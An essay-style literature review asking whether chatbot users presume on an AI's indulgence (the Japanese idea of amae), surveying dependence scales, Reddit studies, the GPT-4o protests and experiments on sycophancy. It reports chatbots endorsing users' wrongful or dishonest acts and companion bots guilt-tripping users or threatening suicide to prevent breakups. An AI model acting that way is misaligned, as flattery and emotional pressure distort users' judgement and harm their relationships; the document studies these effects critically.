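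Even this item does not closely match amae. Wanting a chatbot to understand a question is reasonable, and anyone can lose patience when it gets the question wrong three times. The score also depends on how often the chatbot fails the user. If Ben's chatbot nearly always goes along with him, he has little to be angry about, so he will score lower than someone who presumes just as much but uses a stricter chatbot.

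When Chen and colleagues developed the HAABI, they also dropped the item closest to the idea of owing nothing. The original list included an item about feeling guilty after not talking to the AI for a while, and a reverse-scored item about feeling no guilt or worry because of the AI's response. Other reverse-scored items described the AI as only a tool or just a program. The researchers dropped all the reverse-scored items because they formed a separate group, which the researchers attributed to phrasing. That is a common problem and probably the right explanation. But these items also described an unsentimental attitude to AI, and a sample made up entirely of people with an emotional bond was poorly suited to testing whether that attitude mattered.

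The interviewers had also asked people whether an ideal AI companion should keep "imperfect" traits, such as occasional arguments. That question is quite a good test of whether someone wants indulgence, but none of the 51 original items covered it.

### Young adults who call themselves dependent

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least weekly and asked them directly whether they felt dependent. Participants described AI dependence in their own words, then answered items from existing scales, including those of Sirvent-Ruiz, Yu and Huang. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent.

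On average, even the 74 participants in the dependent group disagreed with the scale items. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The clearest exception was "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot", where their median was 3 out of 4 and the other 216 participants' was 1. Only 7 of the 20 items on problematic use, emotional dependence and addiction clearly separated the two groups.

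The researchers conclude that current scales do not match how young adults experience dependence. Dependent participants described turning to AI first for almost everything, using it to save time, and handing over their learning, decisions and emotional problems to it. Many felt their abilities were fading as a result. One programmer noticed their coding skills getting worse after they spent more time reviewing code and less time writing it. Scales based on craving and distress measure little of this.

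But the study's design may partly explain the mismatch. To avoid making dependence sound shameful, the researchers mentioned in the questionnaire that people are also "dependent" on glasses to see. A participant with that in mind could call herself dependent on ChatGPT and, without contradicting herself, deny that she would feel unbearable emptiness without it. The researchers also removed overlapping items and changed some of the rating scales, so participants did not complete the original questionnaires. The test for separating the two groups was also strict, and the 13 items that failed it still correlated positively, though weakly to moderately, with feeling dependent (0.19 to 0.37).

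Scores were also low in Tran and colleagues' Spanish sample, which consisted of frequent or self-described dependent users. The average answer to each of the 12 items was below the midpoint. The highest was 3.08 out of 6, for feeling more rewarded when completing tasks with the model. Perhaps the items are too strongly worded, or perhaps most people who use chatbots every day are not very dependent on them.

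For Ben, the American study is weak evidence in both directions. People who thought they had a problem also got low scores on existing scales, which makes a low score less reassuring. But presuming on a chatbot's indulgence did not emerge as a theme when young adults described dependence in their own words. This counts somewhat against the hypothesis, although the questions were about dependence, and people who take a chatbot's tolerance for granted may not think of that as dependence.

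One result is closer to Ben's case. The researchers asked how 15 chatbot features affected people's use, and only validation of the user's thoughts and feelings clearly distinguished the two groups. Dependent participants said it somewhat increased their use, while the others said it had no effect. But a person can enjoy validation without presuming on it, because it can come as a pleasant surprise each time.

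### Measures from conversation logs

People may not notice what they take for granted, so researchers might learn more from their conversations than from a questionnaire. Fang and colleagues ran automatic classifiers on the conversations in their trial, as Phang and colleagues did on a larger scale. One classifier was meant to detect distress when the chatbot was unavailable, and it would probably identify Nora. Each classifier flags only one sign, so they do not provide separate scores for attachment and reliance.

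Fang and colleagues also rated how much users disclosed, from 1 to 3, separately for information, thoughts and feelings. Revealing one's own problematic behaviour earns a 3 for information. Ben would get a 3 for explaining how he forgot the birthday, and so would a user who confessed the same thing because she wanted to make amends.

Another 18 classifiers covered the chatbot's side of the conversation, nine for helpful social behaviour and nine for harmful. The concerns behind these measures are far from amae. For example, one of the harmful behaviours is "Ignoring Boundaries", in which the chatbot fails to notice when the user is uncomfortable or needs space. No equivalent classifier covers a user who ignores limits the chatbot has tried to set.

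Some of these classifiers might count indulgence in the chatbot's favour. Validating the user's feelings is on the helpful list, and missing a chance to offer encouragement is on the harmful one. If Ben's chatbot told him that anyone would be hurt by what his sister said, that would count as validation, and it might still count if the chatbot added that he had nothing to apologise for. This was reasonable in a study of loneliness, where a cold reply could do harm, but high marks for warmth do not show whether a chatbot ever objects to anything.

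The participants had also agreed to share their conversations with the researchers. People may swear less and ask for fewer dishonest excuses when they know a research team will receive the transcript, so a trial like this probably underestimates how often they do these things in private.

Logs from ordinary use would avoid that problem. A classifier could in principle count the requests that a friend would have refused and how often the chatbot complied. The other half of the working definition is what the user expected, which is harder to find in a log. Ben's transcript would contain the excuse he asked for, but it wouldn't show whether he had considered that the chatbot might refuse.

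## Whether users treat a chatbot as an indulgent caregiver

If it never occurred to Ben that his chatbot might refuse to write the excuse for the forgotten birthday, then by the working definition he was presuming on its indulgence. A sceptic could reply that nobody indulged him, because the chatbot gave up nothing and would write much the same excuse for anyone who asked. Nobu, by contrast, gives up part of his evening when he fetches Hiroko, and he wouldn't do it for a stranger.

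### The objection that a machine cannot indulge

Indulgence requires that the other party could have refused, and a chatbot that accepts almost everything hardly meets this condition. Acceptance between people also shows closeness because people are selective about it. Hiroko can tell from the lift that Nobu is fond of her, but when the chatbot accepts Ben's excuse, he learns only that the service is working.

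Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026), who work in philosophy, human-computer interaction and law, make a broader version of the objection. They argue that companion chatbots such as Replika draw emotion and attention out of people "where reciprocity is structurally impossible", because the software cannot care about anyone. Each of them used Replika for about two weeks in 2023 and kept a journal. One repeatedly put forward ideas that the journal calls preposterous and dangerous, and met no resistance. The same person disliked choosing the companion's looks, personality and relationship to the user, which felt "proprietary and controlling". If Ben had ordered a friend to his own specifications, the friend's patience would be weak evidence of affection for him.

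But Monti and colleagues also caught themselves looking for motives. All three knew Replika produces text without intending anything by it, yet one briefly wondered whether its enthusiastic agreement was sarcasm. Cheong and colleagues quote a ChatGPT reply, "I don't feel, I don't remember, and I don't care", and note that people attribute care to such systems anyway. So even if the objection is right about chatbots, we may learn little from it about their users.

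Chatbots also don't accept everything. One person in the Reddit study by Shen and colleagues left Character.AI for another service because its content filter was frustrating, and another spent a lot of time learning how to get round ChatGPT's restrictions. But these refusals come from a company's rules and apply to every customer, so users have little reason to take them as a sign of personal dislike.

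The point about selectivity is harder to answer, but a chatbot's acceptance can feel personal even when it isn't. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had judged likely to be by teenagers. They attribute perceived reciprocity, the sense that a chatbot gives something back, to three features: it responds to what the user has just said, seems to remember earlier conversations, and has a recognisable personality. A user who experiences all three could easily believe the chatbot's tolerance is meant for them. Namvarpour and colleagues add that a companion may feel less like a servile tool if it sometimes refuses or negotiates. If so, a chatbot that occasionally objected would be a better partner for amae than one that never did.

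### Amae, pretence or service

One answer to the objection is that Ben's behaviour is still amae, because the working definition concerns only what the user presumes. On this view, Ben can presume on his chatbot's indulgence even if he is mistaken in thinking it indulgent.

Another answer is that users are only pretending at amae. A *New York Times* article (Hill, 2025) describes a 28-year-old woman whose love affair with ChatGPT began when she saw a video of another woman asking it to play a neglectful boyfriend. It replied, "Sure, kitten, I can play that game", so even the neglect was a favour to the user. People who set up such scenes know that they have arranged the chatbot's behaviour, like a child who makes her doll forgive her. Their feelings can still be real. One user in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues said that maternal characters gave "a feeling of care that made me genuinely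 happy".

Amae and pretence overlap, because amae between people involves some acting. Hiroko might put on a babyish voice when she asks for the lift. But Nobu can decline to play along, and she has not told him what to say.

The remaining possibility is that Ben merely expects a service. Fukuzawa (福澤), in *悩みごとの相談相手は、人間よりAI？* (roughly, "Is AI a better confidant than a person?"), points out that Japanese people who ran out of soy sauce once borrowed some from a neighbour as a favour, but now buy it at a convenience store. Listening to people's troubles may likewise be changing from a favour into a service. Fukuzawa cites a survey in which people found a chatbot easier to consult than a best friend or a spouse, as they might if they saw it as a service that is always available.

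The table shows what evidence would favour each answer. The predictions are inferences from the definitions, and nobody has tested them.

| | How the user sees the request | Reaction to a refusal | Reaction on learning that the chatbot treats everyone alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amae all the same | A bit much, but it will accept this from me | Feels slighted by the chatbot | Disappointed |
| Pretended amae | Part of a scene the user has set up | Rewrites the reply or starts the scene again | Unmoved, having known all along |
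| Expectation of service | An ordinary use of the product | Complains to the company or switches | Unmoved, since shops treat everyone alike |

Ben's readiness to use a rival product suggests that he expects a service. His swearing is harder to explain that way, since customers don't usually think that paying entitles them to abuse the staff. He may do all three things in one evening.

### Earlier uses of amae in writing about AI

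Nobody seems to have applied amae to chatbots before, in English or Japanese. A search for "AIに甘える" (to show amae towards an AI) leads to Fukuzawa, who writes about whom people turn to with their worries. Other Japanese writers on people's relationships with AI have started from different ideas.

In *AI時代の自律と依存* ("Autonomy and dependence in the age of AI"), a talk to philosophers at the Science Council of Japan, Ito (2023) suggests treating AI as both a tool and something like a person, whereas others ask which of the two it is. Ito compares AI to livestock and crops, which people breed and feed but do not fully control. The idea that AI is both fits Ben, who calls his chatbot a tool but expects it to understand him.

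*Mikasa* (Ueno, 2026) describes a companion chatbot based on Japanese *oshi* culture, in which fans support a favourite performer or character for years without expecting an exclusive relationship. The chatbot plays a fictional stage actor with a fixed personality, and Ueno tried to avoid excessive affirmation. Because the fan supports the *oshi*, the relationship is closer to the reverse of amae. Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?* reports that Yang and Oshio, at Waseda University in Japan, chose attachment theory.

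Japanese researchers presumably know the word amae, so the fact that they haven't used it counts slightly against the idea, though they may have preferred attachment theory for its ready-made questionnaires and international readership. Ordinary users may use the word more readily. According to Ueno, many people in Japan, especially women, create "AI boyfriends" with ChatGPT or Gemini and publish their conversations on the blogging site note. Researchers could read those posts to see whether the writers use the verb amaeru about their chatbots, and for which requests.

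### A genie is not a caregiver

The "AI Genie" is the nearest thing to presumed indulgence in research on users. Besides the small effort involved, Shen and colleagues stress that chatbots seem limitless and that users can customise them almost at will. They sorted the posts into three types of addiction:

- Escapist Roleplay (125 posts), in which people lose themselves in fictional worlds and characters.
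- Pseudosocial Companion (86 posts), in which they become attached to a chatbot as if it were a person in their life.
- Epistemic Rabbit Hole (13 posts), in which they cannot stop asking questions.

The remaining posts had no clear type.

Much of this is about power and has little to do with indulgence. One user described having "God like powers to change anything" in stories written with ChatGPT, where the characters obeyed whatever rules the user set. Another had built a perfect fantasy world with no problems in it. A genie has to grant wishes, so its master doesn't need to rely on its good nature. Yamaguchi thought of amae as a way of getting something done through another person, which doesn't describe a user who dictates what every character does.

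The companion type is closer to amae. One user, who had struggled with self-esteem, enjoyed "getting complimented endlessly". Another had fallen for a character called "Clingy GF" because, unlike with an ex, the focus was "on me for once". A few people liked being able to say hurtful things to something that could not be hurt. The researchers listed this as the main attraction in only three posts, but they recorded just one per post, so it may have mattered to more people.

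A user who takes a chatbot's tolerance for granted but has no trouble stopping using it would not have posted about addiction. The study can therefore show that some people value being indulged, but not how many value this without being dependent in the usual sense.

### When the companion needs looking after

Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, found nearly the opposite relationship among Replika users. They searched Replika's Reddit community for mental health terms and analysed 582 posts from 2017 to 2021. Users often started using Replika because they were lonely or depressed, and many felt better for it. But Replika also told them that it was lonely and had missed them, and sometimes that it was depressed or wanted to die.

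Many users responded by looking after Replika, which makes the user, if anyone, the indulgent caregiver in these accounts. One felt guilty about not talking to Replika enough and imagined her sitting by the phone. Another told a Replika about the plan to delete it, and it "began to cry"; the user deleted it anyway, then asked other people how to cope with the guilt. A third felt "extreme guilt" for "raising" a depressed Replika by being too negative. Laestadius and colleagues consider this role-taking the feature that separates emotional dependence on Replika from dependence on other technology.

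Users got angry when Replika let them down. It called one person "boring" during a crisis. But asking to be listened to in a crisis is reasonable, as in the example of the boy with the broken arm.

The difference between the genie and the needy companion may have more to do with the products than with the users. At the time, Replika combined an early language model with scripted dialogue, and its maker advertised it as something that "genuinely cares about you". Laestadius and colleagues also selected posts that mentioned mental health, which were likely to express guilt and distress.

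Newer companion chatbots also ask their users for care. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, 13 of whom also shared chat excerpts. When one man said he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another companion threatened suicide when its user wanted to break up. Chen and Hiniker regard such behaviour as deceptive design because it benefits the company by exploiting people's urge to look after a relationship.

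A user can feel both indulged and needed, however. A 20-year-old woman in the study turned to her companion more and more because she could count on him to agree with her. He also asked her every morning whether she really loved him. "I kept swearing," she said, "but he just wouldn't believe me." Between two people, this might be ordinary, if rather tiring, mutual amae. It does not fit amae-style dependence, because the companion asks a great deal of her.

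The teenagers' posts are also mixed. One user described a chatbot as a therapist, friend and partner who would "never ask for anything in return". Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing the chatbot wasn't real. Namvarpour and colleagues don't say how common either attitude was.

In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest why the same kind of product could have such different effects. They interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language community who were in romantic relationships with chatbots, and concluded that a chatbot intensifies whatever emotional state the user brings to it. If chatbots also intensify lasting habits, people who readily feel responsible for others might end up comforting their chatbot, while people used to being waited on might end up like Ben. This is a guess, because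 Pang and colleagues studied emotional states, not habits.

If many companion apps prompt users to care for them, they may be a poor place to look for amae-style dependence, although much of the research is on them. Users can more easily presume that they owe nothing to a general-purpose assistant that never mentions needs of its own.

### What a taxonomy of relational risks counts

*From Reliance to Overreliance* examined conversations directly instead of relying on what people choose to post. Its researchers listed 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance and, separately, 35 harms. Five coders then checked for both in 114 conversations that 110 adults had with Character.AI or Replika. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Twelve conversations contained evidence of harm.

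Presuming on the chatbot's indulgence is not among the 14 behaviours. The closest is distress when the chatbot steps out of its role, which occurred 42 times in eight conversations. In one of these conversations, a man told Replika that his wife had been unfaithful, and it asked his name. He told it to pretend to be human for once. He had expected ordinary attention, not indulgence, and was angry when he didn't get it.

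A woman who was having trouble with her boyfriend is a closer example. Her chatbot companion kept attributing the trouble to her emotional patterns and urging her to change. She told it, "I feel like you're blaming me for what happened." She may have presumed that it would take her side, as Ben does. But the advice may have been unfair, and she kept asking for the chatbot's opinion.

One user showed both of the attitudes that Shen and Laestadius found in different groups. She told her companion that she felt guilty for not making more time for it, and another time complained that it no longer sent her gifts and poems. A single scale from "looks after the chatbot" to "expects to be looked after" would place her somewhere in the middle and misrepresent both attitudes.

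The researchers removed 41 conversations that consisted only of role-play, because lines written for a character may not reflect the user's own feelings. This made sense for their purpose, but it would also have removed most cases of pretended amae.

### Grief and resentment when a model changes

Companies sometimes change or withdraw a chatbot overnight, which gives researchers something like an experiment. Users who were attached to the chatbot should grieve when they lose it, while users who counted on its indulgence should feel resentful when it stops indulging them, even though it is still there.

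The closure of the companion app Soulmate involved only separation. Users described it as the loss of a relationship, according to research cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Replika's February 2023 update was closer to withdrawn indulgence, because the companions remained but abruptly stopped engaging in erotic role-play. Some users took this as a romantic rejection. OpenAI's switch to GPT-5 in August 2025 combined separation with withdrawn indulgence, because it replaced GPT-4o, a model many users loved, with one that was reportedly colder and less sycophantic.

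Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a study of the last two cases by De Freitas and colleagues, who classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika community and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT community. Anger increased in both communities, as did sadness about loss.

The rise was larger for Replika, as one would expect if withdrawn indulgence hurts users more than replacement does. Simpler explanations are that people use Replika for intimacy and that its update came without warning, whereas OpenAI had announced its update in advance.

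Grief and resentment also don't reliably distinguish attachment from amae. Anger is a normal part of losing someone, and the Japanese adults in Kim and Yamaguchi's study felt lonely and sad, not resentful, when they wanted to show amae and couldn't. Finding both emotions after both updates therefore fits almost any explanation.

Whom people are angry with may be more informative. If Nobu refused to fetch her, Hiroko would be cross with Nobu, whereas many chatbot users blame the company rather than the chatbot. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a forum summary of a paper from the MIT Media Lab, reports that users in five online communities often distinguished between themselves, their companion and the company that hosts it. How distressed they were depended less on the technical change than on how they interpreted it.

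In the older Replika posts, some users accused the developers of "lobotomizing" their friends. They treated the companion as a fellow victim, which is closer to role-taking than to amae. One user, who had not heard about an update, thought that "even their Replika" hated them, and was thankful to learn the real reason from other people's posts. That user felt rejected by the companion itself, but an attached person would feel the same, so the post isn't evidence of amae in particular.

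### The protests over GPT-4o

Many ChatGPT users protested the removal of GPT-4o under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored it for paying customers, then ended developers' access in February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 of the protest posts. About 27% expressed a relationship with the model, 13% expressed practical dependence on it, and 6.3% expressed both, so roughly two-thirds expressed neither. Some of the practical complaints came from people who had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it, and who were annoyed as any customer would be when a supplier discontinues a product.

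The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* also reports that posts describing the switch as forced on users were more likely to demand rights and fair treatment, but not more likely to express grief or attachment. Such expressions appeared in 13.6%, 17.1% and 12.9% of posts across three levels of how coerced the writer seemed to feel. The researchers consider the result suggestive because the sample was small.

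This is the best sign so far of a resentment that attachment does not explain. It is only weak evidence of amae, though, because the posters resented how OpenAI had treated them, and people can resent how a company treats them without having expected indulgence from it.

A larger study of the same movement, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), found an explicit claim in 27,560 of 57,419 posts. Some posters wanted financial compensation, as a customer would. Others objected to being called addicted or delusional. About 12% of the posts with a claim raised questions of rights and welfare, but that category combines the rights of users with the ethical treatment of AI, so it would include both a person who feels cheated and a person who worries about what happens to GPT-4o.

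Protesters called the later models "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the protest as grief arising from attachment and, as its title indicates, disputes that the models had become less empathetic. If that is right, "cold" must refer to something else. It may refer to the newer model's reduced sycophancy, which would fit the amae hypothesis quite well, or to changes in style or safety rules. We can't tell from the protests which of these users meant, because they all changed at once.

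The evidence of attachment to one particular model is much clearer. Unlike Ben, who would readily have switched, one user could not move a companion called Rui to a competitor: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

### Coding five statements

Coding a few real statements shows how much judgement the working definition requires. A statement below counts as attachment if the user longs for a particular chatbot or turns to it for comfort, and as amae if the user presumes that the chatbot will accept something out of place. The first example comes from *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a paper on how relationships with chatbots end, and the others come from studies already described. Researchers lightly reworded some of the statements to protect users' privacy.

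| Statement | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A user who has lost a companion feels empty and broken, despite knowing that "she was just lines of code" | Attachment | Mourns one companion and asks nothing of it |
| A woman on taking problems with her boyfriend to her companion: "he's going to tell you that you're right and your boyfriend's wrong" | Amae | Counts on his support whatever the facts are |
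| A woman reminds her companion of the gifts, flowers and poems it used to send: "you don't do those things anymore" | Both | Misses its affection and feels entitled to favours |
| A user on venting to AI: "I can't hurt it the same way I could hurt a real person" | Neither | Nothing for the chatbot to put up with |
| A ChatGPT user calls losing GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business" | Neither | A complaint about a service |

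Most coders would probably agree about the lost companion and the business, but they would disagree more about the woman and her boyfriend. One coder could say that she expects nothing inappropriate, since friends often take each other's side. Another could answer that a good friend would at least ask what the boyfriend had said, and that Behrens counted this sort of side-taking between friends as a kind of amae. A third might code the statement as both, because she also said it felt good to have someone on her side.

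The gifts are hard to code because the user does not seem to have asked for them. A coder who assumed that the companion sent them unprompted would conclude that the companion was indulging her (amayakasu) and record only attachment. A coder who had read the rest of the conversation might do the same, because the user is the woman who felt guilty about neglecting her companion.

The sceptic's objection comes up again with the statement about not hurting the AI. A coder who thinks a chatbot cannot indulge anyone will say the user has found a harmless place to vent, while one who looks only at what the user presumes will call it amae, because the user expects the chatbot to tolerate things a friend would not. More training won't resolve this disagreement, because both coders read the statement the same way. Whoever writes the coding instructions has to decide beforehand whether such statements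 count as amae.

The coders in *From Reliance to Overreliance* worked from whole conversations, and their median agreement on the overreliance behaviours was 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on amae would probably be lower, since coders have to judge both what is out of place and what the user expected. Shen and colleagues raised their agreement from 0.69 to 0.78 after they included only people who reported being addicted themselves. Researchers could narrow amae in a similar way by counting only users who show some awareness that they are asking a lot, but this would exclude Ben, who has never thought about whether he is.

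## Whether being indulged by a chatbot does harm

If indulgence is bad for Ben, the damage should show in how he treats his sister. He might become slower to apologise to her, surer that he was in the right, worse at taking no for an answer, or less willing to do anything for her in return. This could happen even if he didn't mind when the chatbot was down.

Emotional dependence can also damage a relationship, but probably more by using up time and attention. Nora might neglect a friend because she is preoccupied with her chatbot, but apologise as soon as the friend complains.

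Nobody has tested whether presuming on a chatbot's indulgence causes any of these losses. Researchers have tested what happens when a chatbot takes people's side in a quarrel, which provides some evidence about apologising and feeling right. There is much less evidence about accepting refusals and giving in return.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often chatbots approve of what people do. They sent 11,587 queries to 11 language models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and used another language model to classify whether each reply explicitly endorsed the user's action. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

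The researchers used three sets of queries. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. This seems to mean percentage points, because the researchers' chart shows each model's difference from the human rate. Another 2,000 queries came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers had been voted in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The other 6,560 queries described harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

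The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum. Readers there had judged that person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had supposedly done. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with an approving or disapproving chatbot for eight turns.

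The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after approval than after disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7. Repair means apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801 people) | Real quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
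| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

Approval reduced willingness to repair by about 10% in real quarrels, compared with 28% and 21% in the imagined ones. The 10% figure is the better guide to Ben's case. The effect may be smaller in real quarrels because people are harder to sway about a quarrel they remember than about one they have just read.

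Participants also wrote letters to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. A letter is closer to real behaviour than a rating is, though writing one for researchers is easier than apologising to the person directly. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

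A warm, human-like tone did not change how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends, and neither did telling them that the advice came from a person. The approval itself seems to have mattered more than its tone or supposed source.

Cheng and colleagues gave slightly different figures in their 2025 preprint, which reported only two experiments with 1,604 people and put the models' extra endorsement at 50%. They added the experiment on the supposed source of the advice to the *Science* version.

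### How much this tells us about Ben

This is the closest evidence for the hypothesis, because it concerns harm to a relationship, which can occur even if the user doesn't miss the chatbot. Random assignment means the difference in the chatbots' replies caused the difference in people's ratings.

The researchers varied what the chatbot said, not how much indulgence users presumed, and measured neither amae nor emotional dependence. The word "dependence" in their title seems to refer to trusting the chatbot and wanting to use it again, but people can trust a dentist and plan to go back without being emotionally dependent on him. We therefore can't use these data to compare equally dependent people who presume different amounts of indulgence.

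In the experiment that varied the supposed source, approval had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective, which fits poorly with the hypothesis. Participants often called the approving chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest". If Ben knows that his chatbot will take his side whatever he has done, its approval should influence him less than it would someone who thinks it is fair. Amae might even protect people a little from this kind of harm. But Ben may expect the chatbot to agree with him and still feel vindicated when it does.

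Every participant received either approval or disapproval, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from indulgence and how much from disapproval. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

The experiments were also short. Cheng worries that people "will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations" (Stanford University, 2026), but one conversation can show only what someone intends to do shortly afterwards, not whether they have lost a skill.

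*Science* published a commentary on the findings in the same issue, *In defense of social friction* (2026), which accepted that sycophantic AI distorts social judgements and behaviour. In July it published a more sceptical letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's main objection that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people deal with each other in real life, where people also flatter their friends.

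In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human standard is right, because people use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had compared the chatbot with people who had no stake in the quarrel, and got similar results with paid online workers as judges. They leave open whether friends would agree with the user more often than strangers do.

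This gap matters in Ben's case because, if his friends would also have told him that his sister was being unreasonable, the chatbot is not giving him anything unusual. But friends, unlike the chatbot, have to live with the consequences of their advice. A friend who keeps telling Ben that he is right may later have to spend time with his sister, for example at Ben's wedding.

### Three weeks of agreement

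In a longer experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters in which they might be acting unwisely, such as refusing to help someone or ending a friendship.

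People who used the agreeable chatbot became less satisfied with their dealings with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral chatbot. They did not spend less time with others, so the change seems to have been in how they felt about that time. They also came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice.

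Several harms one might expect did not appear. Compared with the neutral group, people who used the agreeable chatbot were no less intellectually humble and did not rate themselves more highly against the average person. They tended to rate themselves more highly against people they knew, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one agreeable conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's view less.

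That last result may seem to contradict the experiments on quarrels. One explanation is that Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, and the disapproval made people contrite. If so, indulgence did less damage than their figures suggest. But Ibrahim and colleagues may have missed an effect. They used a second step to remove validating language from their neutral replies, but users may still have taken the absence of criticism as approval, in which case the neutral group was partly indulged too. The outcomes also differ, since Ben could understand why his sister is hurt and still not apologise.

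Another of their experiments is more relevant to the idea that indulgence makes people less tolerant. After one conversation about a personal problem, 592 people rated how they thought a talk with a particular friend, relative or partner would go. Those who had used the agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18, where d is the difference between groups measured in standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

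These effects are small, and a friend who needs things explained is not refusing anything. To test Ben's tolerance of refusal, researchers would have to watch how he reacts when someone turns him down. The nearest examples from actual use are in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, where some users became upset when their AI companion gave them less attention or care than they expected. But they were upset with the companion, which does not show that they had become less patient with people.

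### Whether manners carry over

Ben swears at his chatbot, and he might eventually start swearing at his sister. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, call this carry-over "norm leakage". Older research found that people bring manners, such as politeness, to their dealings with computers. Gu and colleagues suggest that people may now also bring habits from chatbots to their dealings with each other, because blunt commands work well on chatbots and users rarely have to apologize to them.

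The experiment by Tey and colleagues that Gu and colleagues describe is the most relevant to Ben. All 1,261 participants talked to GPT-4, but the researchers told some of them that it was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was AI made more demanding requests and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly (d = 0.24). Since the model was the same, the difference must have come from what people believed about it, and Ben's belief that he owes nothing to software is a belief of this sort. But Gu and colleagues' description of the comparison doesn't show whether talking to AI made people harsher or talking to "Alex" made them kinder.

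Other experiments have less to do with indulgence. In a study of economic games with 4,171 participants, Harrell and Traeger found that people cooperated less with other people after playing with bots that had refused to cooperate. In another study, unfair treatment by AI made people less willing to punish an unrelated wrongdoer. The AI in both studies treated people badly, whereas Ben's chatbot treats him almost too well. If people pass on the treatment they receive, an indulgent chatbot might make its users more indulgent toward other people.

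Harrell and Traeger also found that playing with bots of any kind reduced perspective-taking and concern for others. That is more worrying for Ben, though playing an economic game with a bot is very different from complaining to a chatbot about a sister.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) compared groups labelled as human with groups labelled as including AI, and found no significant difference in what participants considered an acceptable contribution. Participants also expected others to contribute much the same amount. This result concerns behaviour towards the group itself, not towards other people later, but it suggests that people don't automatically lower their standards when AI is involved.

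Gu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence is short-term and that nobody knows how long the effects last. Some people may use chatbots to practise patience. None of these studies followed indulged users to see whether they did less for their friends, so the worry that such users give less in return remains mostly theoretical.

### Choosing the chatbot over people

A person who takes fewer problems to friends will hear fewer objections from them. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can begin by accident. Someone asks a chatbot to help with a tense email, mentions how upset they are, gets a sympathetic reply, and is more likely to confide in the chatbot next time. The paper calls this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later ones easier than others.

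Their main evidence is the four-week ChatGPT trial, in which participants said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a person or an AI.

| Daily conversations | Preference for people | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Any topic | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Impersonal topics | Little change | Little change |

The researchers assigned the topics at random, so personal conversation probably caused the shift. But the shift was in stated preferences, and the participants may not have confided in their friends any less. It occurred with ordinary ChatGPT, which had not been told to act as a supportive companion.

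Impersonal topics barely changed these preferences, yet they were the topics associated with a steeper rise in emotional dependence among heavy users. This is a small sign that chatbots can change people's relationships in ways that scales of emotional dependence don't measure. It is not evidence of amae, since people may have preferred the chatbot only because it was available at midnight.

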